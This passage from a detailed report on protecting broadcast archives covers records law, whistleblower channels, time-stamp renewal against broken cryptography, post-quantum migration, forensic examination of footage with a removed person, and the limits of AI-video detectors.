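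Canada's Access to Information Act deals more directly with orders from superiors. It makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to alter or falsify a record in order to deny someone a right of access, or to direct another person to do so. However, prosecutors must prove that intent. The Act also does not apply to the journalistic material of CBC/Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster, so it would probably not protect a news programme in the broadcaster's archive.

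Prosecutions under section 2071 are rare. TRAC's *Concealment, removal, or mutilation generally*, from a research centre at Syracuse University that tracks federal enforcement, lists two in fiscal year 2026. The National Archives' *Unauthorized Disposition of Federal Records* lists the cases the agency has handled since October 2016. Most concern loss or destruction, with causes such as mould, floods and termites. Two of the allegations concern alteration, one of an Air Force discharge certificate and the other of records of families crossing the Mexican border. The agency closed both as unfounded.

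The small number of alteration cases could mean that the law deters people or that nobody notices the changes. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, a three-year sentence matters little to someone deciding whether to edit the 1989 programme. Keeping hashes and copies outside the archive would raise that chance and probably deter more people than a longer sentence would.

### Staff who report a change

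The technician who receives the order may be the only person who can report it. US law prohibits reprisals against federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is illegal, but protection elsewhere depends on the country and the employer. Even a protected employee may wait a long time for an answer. In January 2025 a union president, citing a whistleblower's first-hand account, reported that the US housing department had improperly disposed of 200 boxes of records. The National Archives has listed that case as pending.

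An archive can make reporting less dangerous by ensuring that nobody has to smuggle out footage to prove a claim. If a university has the old hashes, the technician only has to tell it which programme to check. The university can then order a copy of the master, or ask an auditor to inspect it, without revealing that anyone spoke. The staff handbook should give the university's contact details, because reports to an internal hotline may reach the director.

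Copying evidence is legally safer than taking it. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1663* cites a 1972 ruling that merely photocopying records does not violate section 2071. Copying confidential footage could still break other laws or an employment contract.

### When the state owns the archive, the auditor and the courts

Independent courts can order a government to preserve records even when it disputes the records law itself. In 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act, which governs White House records, was unconstitutional. Historians and transparency groups sued. On 20 May a judge ordered officials to follow the Act and preserve text messages about their work, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), a press release from one of the plaintiffs. The government appealed,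 and Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* describes appeals judges pressing its lawyer on the limits of the president's authority over the records.

If the government also controls the judges, no court will issue such an order. A domestic auditor can certify the altered programme, a deposit library can replace its copy, and a prosecutor can charge the technician who objected. Adding more domestic institutions to a LOCKSS network does not help.

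That leaves evidence outside the state's reach, most of which must be there before the order is given. A foreign partner with a copy from 2026 can show that the archive's version changed in 2030. Viewers may have home recordings, as they did when RTHK deleted its programmes, and people who appeared in the broadcast may be willing to testify from abroad. The government can call any of this evidence fake, but that will be harder if the foreign copy matches a hash that independent witnesses recorded years earlier.

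Foreign partners have their own governments and budgets, and a friendly country can become unfriendly. An archive should therefore place copies in at least two countries, under agreements that let it add new versions but never withdraw old ones. Its staff may have to make these arrangements while the director still supports the plan, since a later director could forbid further deposits.

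## Keeping the proof valid for decades

A foreign partner that receives a copy of the 1989 programme in 2026 may not need it until 2066. The footage will probably still play by then, but the cryptography that protects it may no longer be secure. If the station had signed the programme in 1989, it might well have used a 512-bit key for RSA, a signature method that relies on very large numbers being hard to split into their prime factors. Researchers factored a 512-bit number in 1999. Since then, anyone with enough computers could have signed an altered programme in the station's name and dated it 1989.

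### Expired certificates, closed companies and dead formats

A certificate expires, often only a year or a few years after issue. The signature is still mathematically sound after that, but a reader has to know that the archive signed before the certificate expired and that nobody had reported the key stolen by then. By the time a reader checks, the issuer may have closed or thrown away its old records, so the archive should save the issuer's certificates with each signature, along with the issuer's confirmation that the key was still valid on the day of signing.

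Saved certificates also let readers check time-stamps from an authority that has closed. But if readers can check a proof only through one company's website, they can't check it after the company closes.

If the archive converts its master to a new file format in 2035 and discards the old file, the 2026 time-stamp refers to a file that nobody has. The 2026 date still applies to the pictures after a lossless conversion if the archive also time-stamped the list of frame hashes then.

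### Broken signatures and broken hashes

Someone who breaks a signature method can sign as the archive without stealing its key. They can also sign as a time-stamp authority that uses the same method, and choose any date. A forger in 2040 could edit a person out of a 1989 programme, sign the altered version as the archive and attach a time-stamp token dated 2026. The forged signatures would pass the same checks as the genuine ones.

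As with MD5, attackers who break a hash function typically learn to make pairs of files with the same hash long before they can match the hash of an existing file. Researchers published the first MD5 pair in 2004. If the archive hashed a genuine file before this kind of break, that hash is still good evidence. A way to match existing hashes would be worse, because a forger could then make an altered programme that matches the 2026 record.

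Quantum computers are a nearer threat to signatures than to hashes. A large quantum computer could work out the secret keys for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. The best known quantum attack on SHA-256 would reduce the search for a matching file from about 2^256 steps to 2^128, which is still far too many to carry out.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to replace methods vulnerable to quantum computers with "post-quantum" methods designed to resist them, as Moody, Perlner and colleagues describe in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). It will disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

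### Renewing the evidence

An archive can keep old evidence useful by time-stamping it again before the methods behind it fail. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard published in 2007 as RFC 4998, sets out how to do this:

1. The archive builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of its 400,000 masters, gets one time-stamp for the root and keeps an inclusion proof for each recording.
2. Before the token's certificate expires or its signature method weakens, the archive hashes the token and gets a new time-stamp for the result, signed with a stronger method. One new token covers the whole collection, and nobody has to read any video.
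3. Before the hash function weakens, the archive reads every file again and hashes it with a new function. It combines each new hash with a hash of the older evidence, builds a new tree and time-stamps the root.
4. A reader checks the newest token first, then works backwards. Each token must have existed before the methods behind it failed.

When the archive changes the hash function, it has to reread the files, because a new time-stamp on an old hash proves only that the hash existed. If two files share that hash, the time-stamp cannot show which one the archive had.

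Renewal for the 1989 programme might go as follows. NIST's 2030 date is real, but the later events are invented. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are two of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, and SHA3-512 is a hash function with a different design from SHA-256.

| Year | Reason | What the archive does | What it has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | First time-stamp | Hashes the masters with SHA-256 and gets a token signed with RSA | Every master |
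| 2029 | NIST will deprecate RSA after 2030 | Time-stamps the 2026 token, using ML-DSA | The old token |
| 2038 | The authority's certificate will soon expire | Time-stamps the 2029 token, using SLH-DSA | The old token |
| 2046 | Researchers find early weaknesses in SHA-256 | Hashes the masters with SHA3-512 and time-stamps the new hashes with the old evidence | Every master |
| 2057 | Another certificate will soon expire | Time-stamps the 2046 token | The old token |
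| 2066 | A historian questions the programme | Supplies the file and its evidence | One file |

By 2066 anyone may be able to forge a 2026 RSA token. The historian can still rely on the genuine 2026 token, because the 2029 token shows that it existed while RSA was still secure, and each later token protects the one before it.

The rereading in 2046 would take as long as a full fixity check, and an insider could use it to get new, valid evidence for an altered master if staff hash whatever is on the disk. The software should therefore first check each file against a partner's copy of the old hashes, and stop if the file doesn't match.

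### What a missed renewal destroys

Suppose the archive skips the 2029 renewal and someone publishes a practical attack on RSA in 2034. The next year, a forger makes a token dated 2026 for the version without the person. The archive and the forger both have tokens with the same date, and no calculation can show which is genuine. If the archive renews its evidence in 2036, it can prove only that its file existed by then, not that it existed in 2026, even though nobody has altered the recording.

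The loss is worse if an administrator replaced the master in 2030. The 2026 token was the evidence against the replacement, and the administrator can now call it a forgery. The archive is left with evidence that does not depend on a signature, such as a printed hash in a library or the foreign partner's copy.

A broken signature method also helps a dishonest institution deny what it signed. If it signed and released an altered clip in 2026, it could say in 2036 that someone had forged its signature. A journalist who keeps such a clip as evidence should time-stamp it independently and renew that time-stamp too.

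### The December 2026 warnings

The US AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the companies, they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027.

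The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. By 6 December, neither they nor the US government had said whether the findings only weaken the assumptions behind some standards or break them completely, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. His post, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), is a strong hint about which algorithms are affected, but not an official identification.

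A separate Anthropic paper, published on 30 November, added to the confusion by describing a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind ML-DSA. The attack would almost certainly require a quantum computer and nearly unimaginable computing power, according to CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026). NIST remains confident in its standards, and according to the joint statement, the weaknesses in current cryptography are unrelated to this paper.

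On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies said that AI companies' discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told them to find and remove several unapproved methods, though it did not describe any as broken. It suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2031 to replace signatures in their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. NIST now plans a faster timetable for retiring the older methods.

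Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse stressed that its deadlines were not optional.

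Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". This is less reassuring for archives than for bank customers, because governments are among the more likely forgers of political footage.

### What the findings mean for signatures made today

A signature that an archive makes in 2026 has to hold for as long as people may dispute the footage. Most organisations can replace a weak signature method without losing anything, because their signatures need to hold only briefly, such as while a visitor connects to a website. The archive also cannot wait for the details. If the findings do concern RSA or elliptic curves, nobody outside the companies can tell when time-stamps signed with those methods stopped being reliable, because the companies have not given dates.

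The archive should renew the evidence now. It can hash all its tokens and signed log roots together, then have that one hash dated by a method that doesn't depend on RSA or elliptic curves. It could use a post-quantum time-stamp, if an authority offers one, or publish the hash in a printed newspaper. Even if a sceptic argued that someone with secret knowledge forged a token in the autumn of 2026, the renewal would still show that the hash of the 1989 master existed by that December.

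Anchoring in Bitcoin should also work, because an OpenTimestamps proof consists of hashes. Bitcoin's owners spend their coins with elliptic-curve signatures, and breaking those signatures would not let a forger change an old date. It could, however, lead to thefts and drive away the people who run the network.

The file hashes are probably safe. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, builds its signatures from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. If the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, they are unlikely to include a way to make a different file that matches an existing SHA-256 hash. This is an inference from a short statement, and it does not rule out progress on making pairs of files with the same hash.

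### How long a C2PA manifest lasts

C2PA's signatures belong to the families that NIST is retiring. The standard allows seven signature algorithms, according to docs.rs' *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, from the documentation for an open-source C2PA toolkit. ES256, ES384, ES512 and Ed25519 use elliptic curves, while PS256, PS384 and PS512 use RSA. This list dates from an early version of the standard, but docs.rs' *c2pa 0.82.1*, which covers a 2026 release of the toolkit, lists the same seven and no post-quantum option. An archive should therefore plan as if standard manifests will keep using these algorithms for some time.

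C2PA intends manifests to remain valid after the signer's certificate expires if a time-stamp shows that the signature was made before then. Without a time-stamp, a clip signed in 2026 with a one-year certificate would stop validating in 2027. But the time-stamp is also a signature, and the software checks whether the time-stamping authority's certificate was valid at the time given in the time-stamp. A forger who can forge the authority's signature can choose that time. A manifest therefore remains reliable after the signer's certificate expires only while the time-stamp's algorithm is sound, or if the archive has renewed the evidence elsewhere.

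On 3 December, in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the Chrome team gave 102 days' notice that the browser would stop trusting certificate issuers' keys that use an elliptic curve called P-256, starting on 15 March 2027. The change applies to websites, not to C2PA, but the toolkit can use the same curve for ES256. If C2PA's trust list changed as abruptly, an archive might have to sign years of releases again.

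Post-quantum signatures also take up more space. An ES256 signature is 64 bytes long, while the smallest versions of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA need 2,420 and 7,856 bytes. The difference hardly matters for a 20-second clip, but for a live bulletin with 300 signed segments, SLH-DSA would add about 2.4 megabytes, compared with 19 kilobytes for ES256.

An archive can keep using C2PA in the meantime, because C2PA signatures still stop ordinary forgers. If the archive logs the hash of every released manifest, it can also sign the log's root once a day with a post-quantum method. That signature protects all the day's releases, although a viewer's app probably won't check it.

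### Two hash functions, paper and plain files

After replacing RSA, the archive should stay ready to change methods again, because the new one may also prove weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, which no production system used. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told CyberScoop that every round of its evaluations had eliminated at least one algorithm because of newly found flaws. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore treats the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one of them.

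The archive can prepare for the failure of a hash function by computing two hashes of each file from the start, for example SHA-256 and SHA3-256. Software can compute both in one reading, and the hash lists stay small. If SHA-256 fails unexpectedly in 2046, the SHA3-256 hash from 2026 still identifies the file, and the archive does not have to reread ten petabytes in an emergency. The two hashes should have time-stamps from different authorities that use different signature methods, so that a single undisclosed break does not undermine both.

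Paper is useful because no mathematical discovery can change the printed copies already on library shelves. The archive should therefore print two hashes in its annual report, one from each hash function, and several partners should keep the full lists on offline media. A reader then has to trust the libraries' custody and at least one of the hash functions, but not any signature.

The archive also has to be able to export its evidence from the system that produced it. A vendor's on-screen confirmation is no use if the vendor closes, and staff cannot renew a token they cannot export. The export should include the tokens, certificates, log proofs, frame lists and a plain-text explanation of how to check them. Once a year, a partner could try to verify the 1989 programme from these files on a computer with no internet connection. If the partner fails, the archive can still ask the people who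 built the system for help.

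## Examining footage that was never hashed

Suppose the archive's only digital copy of the 1989 programme is the undocumented file from 2009, and nobody hashed it before this year. A historian remembers someone standing at the side of a press conference 12 minutes in, but the file shows only a wall there. An examiner should hash the file as it is and work on a copy, so that nobody can blame the examination for what it finds. The evidence to look for, from strongest to weakest, is:

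1. the original tape or film, played or scanned again
2. copies that left the archive before the suspected change
3. logs, scripts, transcripts and press reports from the time
4. the structure of the file and traces of earlier compression
5. shadows, geometry, grain and sound
6. the results of detection software

The top three come from outside the file, so someone who altered the file may not have been able to alter them too. The others depend on the forger's mistakes, and better forgeries contain fewer of them.

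### The tape and other copies

If the broadcast tape survives, the examiner plays it again, preferably on a different machine, and lines up the new transfer with the 2009 file. The hashes will differ, but it will be obvious if a person is missing from frames 18,000 to 18,149.

The tape itself could be a forgery, since someone could record an altered programme back onto an old cassette. The examiner should check that the label, the brand of tape and the time code fit the station's log. Square blocks left by digital compression would be very hard to explain on a tape supposedly recorded in 1989.

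A second copy might be a viewer's VHS tape, a foreign station's recording or a later documentary that used the same shot. It is useful only if it comes from before the change. Shared faults can reveal where a copy came from. If a supposed home recording has the same dropouts as the 2009 file, it probably came from that file or from the damaged tape. A home recording made in Europe may also contain remnants of teletext, a text service carried in the television signal, and software can sometimes recover the date from them.

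Pictures from another camera at the same event are also useful. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how news organisations reached conflicting conclusions from the same bystander footage of the 2023 explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital. The Associated Press amended its analysis when new videos appeared. For the press conference, a photographer's negatives might settle who stood by the wall.

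Failing to find footage is weak evidence that none exists. A Marine cameraman, Bill Genaust, filmed the 1945 raising of the US flag on Iwo Jima in colour. Yet when DW traced an AI-generated video of the scene to the famous photograph, it said that no authentic footage of the moment exists. The AI video is still a fake, but an archive that finds no other footage should say only that, and list where it looked.

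### Rebuilding a baseline from partial copies

Suppose the tape is lost, but a viewer's VHS recording covers the last 25 minutes of the 30-minute programme, or 37,500 frames. If the recording is genuine and the pictures match, the archive can move the baseline for those frames back to 1989. The baseline for the first 7,500 frames is still the day the archive first hashed the file.

The archive should record its findings frame by frame, with the source and date of each piece of evidence. A VHS recording loses much of the fine detail in a broadcast, so it might show that a person was there but not who it was. The archive should also hash the VHS transfer and keep it as a separate file, because pasting its frames into the master would create another altered recording.

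Documents can show what to look for in the footage, though they cannot restore missing frames. A script might name the speakers, and a shot list might give the length of each shot. A newspaper in another city's library is harder for an insider to alter than the station's own log. But a report that someone attended a press conference doesn't show that the camera filmed them.

### Traces in the file and the picture

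Formats such as H.264 store some frames complete and others mainly as changes from neighbouring frames. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that investigators have long used this structure to detect video that has been compressed twice. For example, if the 2009 file originally had a complete frame every 12 frames, and someone edited it and saved it again with a different interval, a faint pattern might still repeat every 12 frames. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025) cites work on such traces and on noise and motion.

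A repeating compression pattern throughout the file shows only that someone saved it again, which archives often do for good reasons. A gap of exactly 150 frames in the pattern is more suspicious. A forger who starts from an uncompressed copy leaves no such pattern. The file's metadata may contain a simpler contradiction, such as the name of an encoder released in 2026 in a file supposedly untouched since 2009.

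The examiner then looks for signs that a person was removed, such as a leftover shadow on the wall or a minister looking towards nobody. *TripleFlow* (2026), which presents a removal tool, explains that removing an object exposes background that must be reconstructed, and a poor reconstruction shows errors in geometry, texture and shading.

If someone has been removed from in front of a wall, the rest of the shot may show what the wall really looked like. Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Recoverability-Aware Evaluation of Diffusion Video Inpainting and Object Removal* that AI removal tools don't use all of the background visible in other frames. If the camera pans and reveals a poster that the person had partly hidden, the examiner can compare the real poster with the version in the suspect frames. If neither the camera nor the person moves, an earlier shot of the same wall may help.

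Tape noise changes from frame to frame, so a patch that is too smooth or whose noise doesn't change deserves attention. Interlacing can also reveal a patch. European television in 1989 showed 50 half-pictures a second, each containing every other line of the frame. If the camera moves, the edges of objects should shift slightly between the two halves of a frame, but a patch made by software that works on whole frames may lack this shift. A jump in the soundtrack's background hum can reveal a cut, but the sound will be intact if the forger changed only the picture.

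Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. Tape players hide dropouts by repeating nearby lines, and noise reduction smooths plain walls. A person-shaped patch that lasts exactly one shot is harder to explain, especially if the shot also contains a shadow with nothing visible to cast it.

### How well software detects generated video

Henk van Ess, a verification expert quoted by Abu-Fadel, says that investigators will probably fail if they rely only on a detector or only on traditional detective work. Investigators should use software last because its result is hardest to interpret without the other evidence.

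Most research concerns wholly generated clips, which correspond to a synthetic programme replacing the real one. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real clip. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent.

For *VICA*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on real videos and the output of one generator, Open-Sora. They then tested them on AIGVDBench, a collection presented in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), and on other collections. Their own detector, VICA, also learned from local edits. These are its AUC scores and those of three earlier detectors, in per cent:

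| Detector | Open-Sora (familiar) | Average of 20 open-source generators, including Open-Sora | Average of 11 closed-source generators | GVF, another collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICA | 100 | 93.5 | 90.1 | 87.0 |
| DeCoF | 100 | 90.1 | 75.8 | 21.4 |
| WaveRep | 100 | 76.4 | 83.7 | 24.1 |
| DeMamba | 100 | 72.4 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

All four detectors are perfect on the familiar generator. On GVF, the three earlier ones do worse than guessing because they tend to score real videos as more suspicious than fakes. Newer methods can do much better on unfamiliar generators. The detector in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) was right about 97 to 99 per cent of the time on several generators it had not seen in training.

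Detectors do worse on the kind of footage that forgers might want to fake. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 17,886 videos of wars, disasters and similar events, 1,830 of them real. Seven detectors that had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 per cent AUC on public tests averaged between 43.9 and 57.3 per cent on these videos.

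*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos with simulated social media compression. When each detector was allowed to flag 1 per cent of real videos as fake, the best one caught 14.1 per cent of the fakes.

The damage from compression depends on how often it happens. In *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), the average AUC stayed above 92 per cent after a single fairly strong H.264 compression. The detector in *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (2026) lost up to 16 points of accuracy and ended at 74 per cent. In Liu and colleagues' test, WaveRep's AUC fell from 93 per cent to close to chance within five rounds. When Liang and colleagues simulated the whole process of sharing a video, the proportion of fakes caught by five versions of specially trained AI models fell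 from 46 to 1.4 per cent. An examiner should therefore test the archive's best copy, not a clip from social media.

### Finding a removed person

Local edits are harder for software to detect because nearly all of the picture is real. The largest recent test collection for this is *AINPAINT* (Montibeller, Boato and Verdoliva, 2026), which has 25,272 clips with objects removed by nine methods. Its clips are only 432 × 240 pixels.

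Lin and colleagues trained VICA on two of the methods and tested it on eight. They measured the overlap between the area it marked and the altered area, where 100 per cent is a perfect match. VICA scored 72.7 per cent, but only about 61 per cent after the video was compressed once with H.264 or HEVC. An older tool, TruVIL, scored 14.8 per cent, although *Trusted Video Inpainting Localization via Deep Attentive Noise Learning* (2024), which introduced it, had reported "remarkable robustness".

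VICA also marked 0.39 per cent of regions in genuine videos. It divides the picture into 576 regions, so this is about two false marks at any moment. Our missing person would have covered about six regions. The false marks were mostly on featureless backgrounds such as sky and water, and a plain studio wall might cause them too.

In *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026) tested the edits closest in length to ours. They inserted generated segments, mostly between 125 and 262 frames long, into 100 genuine videos. Their better method found 54 per cent of the fake frames, and 83 per cent of the frames it flagged were fake. It raised false alarms on five of 100 untouched videos. The method looks for sudden changes between frames, so the ordinary cuts in a news programme could cause errors. The inserted frames were also wholly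 generated, whereas our forger changed about 1 per cent of each picture.

Some editing tools redraw the whole picture, even if the user asks for one small change. According to *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025), a study of still images, tools that locate edits often fail in this case. If a service redrew all 150 frames, software might detect that AI had processed them but not show where the person had stood.

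### Why old footage may set off false alarms

There appears to be no published test of these detectors on digitised film or videotape. The real clips in the tests are mostly modern web video, so nobody knows how often the detectors would wrongly flag a 1989 broadcast. There are several reasons to expect trouble:

- Film grain and tape noise can hide the faint patterns that detectors look for, or resemble them. Liu and colleagues found that one detector's false-alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points on real videos with camera faults such as sensor noise and unsteady focus.
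- Software that converts interlaced video to whole frames has to estimate half the lines in each picture. It can leave jagged edges and invented detail.
- Upscaling fills in pixels that the camera never recorded, as an AI generator does.
- Restoration may use AI openly. Zhu (2025), in *Reanimating the Archive*, discusses an early film that AI gave colour, extra frames and higher resolution. Such processing can also erase scratches, flicker and grain. A detector that reports AI in this film is right, but the result doesn't show that anyone falsified what happened.

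Cakiroglu and colleagues showed that the rate at which detection methods wrongly flag real clips depends heavily on where the clips come from. They set several methods to flag 5 per cent of the real clips in one collection. Each method then flagged at least 15 per cent of the clips in some other real collection, and one method flagged every clip in another collection. Frame rate and file format had large effects. One method flagged about a quarter of the real clips in an older format, but at most 6 per cent after they were converted to H.264.

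Resetting the threshold on real clips from the target collection brought false alarms back to about 5 per cent, but one method then caught only 22 per cent of the fakes, down from 39. An archive could set its threshold the same way, using fresh transfers from tapes it trusts. It should also remove people from some of these transfers to measure how many of these edits the software catches.

Tools already in use make similar mistakes on photographs. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* reports that in a NewsGuard audit in May 2026, five leading tools wrongly flagged an average of 13.3 per cent of authentic photographs. Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool.

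Combining detectors does not always help. A Canadian team is building a free tool for courts that combines the votes of several algorithms. The team's co-director, Maura Grossman, had tried it in two real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful (Loriggio, 2026, *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'*).

### Two thousand false alarms

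Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if alterations are rare. Suppose 10 of an archive's 100,000 clips are altered, and a detector catches 90 per cent of altered clips and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine ones. It flags 9 altered clips and 0.02 × 99,990, or about 2,000, genuine ones, so only about one in 223 of its alarms is correct.

Published results would give even worse odds. The table applies two of them to the same archive, although neither comes from a test on old television. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026), the source of the last row, warns against accusing anyone based on its detector's scores alone.

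| Detector | Altered clips found | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 9 | 2,000 | 0.45% |
| Best result in Liu and colleagues: catches 14.1%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.4 | 1,000 | 0.14% |
| *Latent Advection Deficit*: catches 90%, wrongly flags 26% | 9 | 26,000 | 0.03% |

Long recordings produce more false alarms. A half-hour programme contains 300 six-second stretches. If the software judges each one separately and wrongly flags 2 per cent, it will raise about six false alarms in every genuine programme.

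Screening can still save work if there is a reliable way to check the alarms. Suppose each of the 100,000 clips is a half-hour programme whose tape survives, and the detector gives one result per programme. Playing every tape would take 50,000 hours. Playing only the 2,009 flagged ones would take about 1,005 hours and still find nine of the ten alterations. Without tapes or other copies, the archive could not determine which of the roughly 2,000 flagged programmes had been altered.

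Screening also works better on a small group of suspicious recordings. The assumed detector flags 90% of altered clips and 2% of unaltered ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of alteration by 45. If 20 of 200 disputed clips are altered, the detector finds 18 and wrongly flags about four, so more than four in five alarms are correct.

Processing time is another reason to start small. VICA handles about ten 16-frame clips a second on the four graphics processors that Lin and colleagues used. The 1989 programme would take nearly five minutes, and a collection of 400,000 such programmes about three and a half years.

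### The 1989 programme with its tape

Suppose the broadcast tape survives and shows a woman beside the wall for six seconds. The 2009 file has the same shot, with the same camera movement and the same people, but without her. An alternative cut of the programme would probably use a different shot, so it is not a likely explanation. The label and time code fit the station's log, and nothing suggests that anyone re-recorded the tape. The examiner could write:

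> A person visible in 150 frames of the broadcast tape is missing from the file. The other frames match, apart from differences that normal copying explains. Someone removed the person from the file or from a copy it came from. We cannot tell who did it, when or why.

The person missing from the file is visible on the tape, so a detector that found no signs of alteration in the file would not weaken this conclusion. A matching VHS recording would strengthen it further.

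If the tape also shows only a wall, the examiner can say that the file matches the tape and that the historian may be remembering a different broadcast. The footage could have been edited before it aired, but in 1989 that would have required difficult effects work.

### The 1989 programme without its tape

Now suppose that the tape is gone and nobody has found another copy. A newspaper report places the woman at the press conference. In the file, a patch of wall is smoother than its surroundings for exactly the length of the shot, and the software marks the same area. But the software tends to mark plain walls, and the smooth patch could come from noise reduction. These two signs may therefore have the same innocent cause, and the examiner should not count them as independent evidence. An honest conclusion would be:

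> The woman attended the press conference, but we cannot establish whether the original broadcast showed her. Part of the picture has signs of local processing, which could have been done to remove her or to reduce noise.

If the patch also contained a shadow with no matching person or object, or a poster whose lettering differed from the same poster in another shot, the examiner could go further and fairly call the footage "probably altered." Identifying the woman would still depend on the newspaper and the historian's memory.

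An examiner who finds no suspicious signs should report that without calling the file authentic. Suppose the other evidence suggests a 20 per cent chance that someone altered the file. The best detector in the test by Liu and colleagues missed 86 per cent of fakes. If a detector that weak flags nothing, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent.

The archive should publish the new hash with the examiner's findings. If a viewer's VHS tape turns up in 2035, the archive can then compare it with the same file the examiner studied.

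## Answering fake archive footage and false accusations of fakery

A forger can change what people believe about 1989 without touching the archive. They can generate a press conference that never took place, add a station logo and tape noise, and post it as archive footage. The archive's masters, hashes and outside copies stay intact, but they help only people who think to check the footage against them.

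### Invented scenes from real places

On 13 January 2026, Germany's concentration camp memorials and other museums, archives and research institutes published an open letter about AI-generated pictures of the camps (Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms*, 2026). The pictures show supposed reunions of prisoners and liberators, or crying children behind barbed wire. The signatories blame "content farms", which earn advertising money from emotional posts, and people who want to dilute the facts or confuse victims with perpetrators. Germany's government also demanded that platforms stop the pictures, CTV News reported.

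*AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (Possin, 2026) analysed 100 Facebook posts from June to August 2026, mainly about the Neuengamme camp in Hamburg. Facebook had labelled 34 per cent of the posts as AI-generated, but only 16 per cent of the videos. The still pictures mostly imitated historical photographs, while the videos often looked like feature films. The posts were not a random sample, so the figures don't show how often Facebook labels AI content in general.

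Some fakes use the names of real people. In *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, Summers describes Facebook pages that passed off AI-generated images as historical photographs of Australian survivors.

Memorial staff believe that such pictures affect how people see the Nazi era. One told CBS News that the results of denying or trivialising the Holocaust were visible in some younger visitors, particularly those from parts of eastern Germany where far-right thinking dominates. This first-hand observation cannot separate the effect of AI pictures from that of local politics.

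Forgers also imitate broadcasts. *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (Veltman, 2026) reports on false clips of the American late-night hosts Jimmy Kimmel and Jon Stewart, which are easier to make than other celebrity deepfakes. A broadcaster can answer such a clip by showing what the host said that night. Fakes like those in Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) are harder to answer, because if a protest never took place, no archive has a recording of it to compare with the false one.

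Counting posts does not show how many people saw or believed them, and reliable viewing figures are hard to find.

### What false pictures do to memory

In *Changing History* (2007), Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus showed 299 Italian adults either original or doctored news photographs of two protests. The doctored version of the 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks in Beijing showed crowds lining both sides of the road. The doctored picture of a peaceful march in Rome in 2003 included riot police and a masked demonstrator.

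People who saw the added crowds estimated that more people had taken part in the Beijing protest. Those who saw the altered Rome picture recalled more violence, injuries and damage, and were less willing to join future protests. Some participants may have known little about either event and relied on the picture for information. The study is therefore stronger evidence that false pictures change what people say about the past than that they overwrite existing memories.

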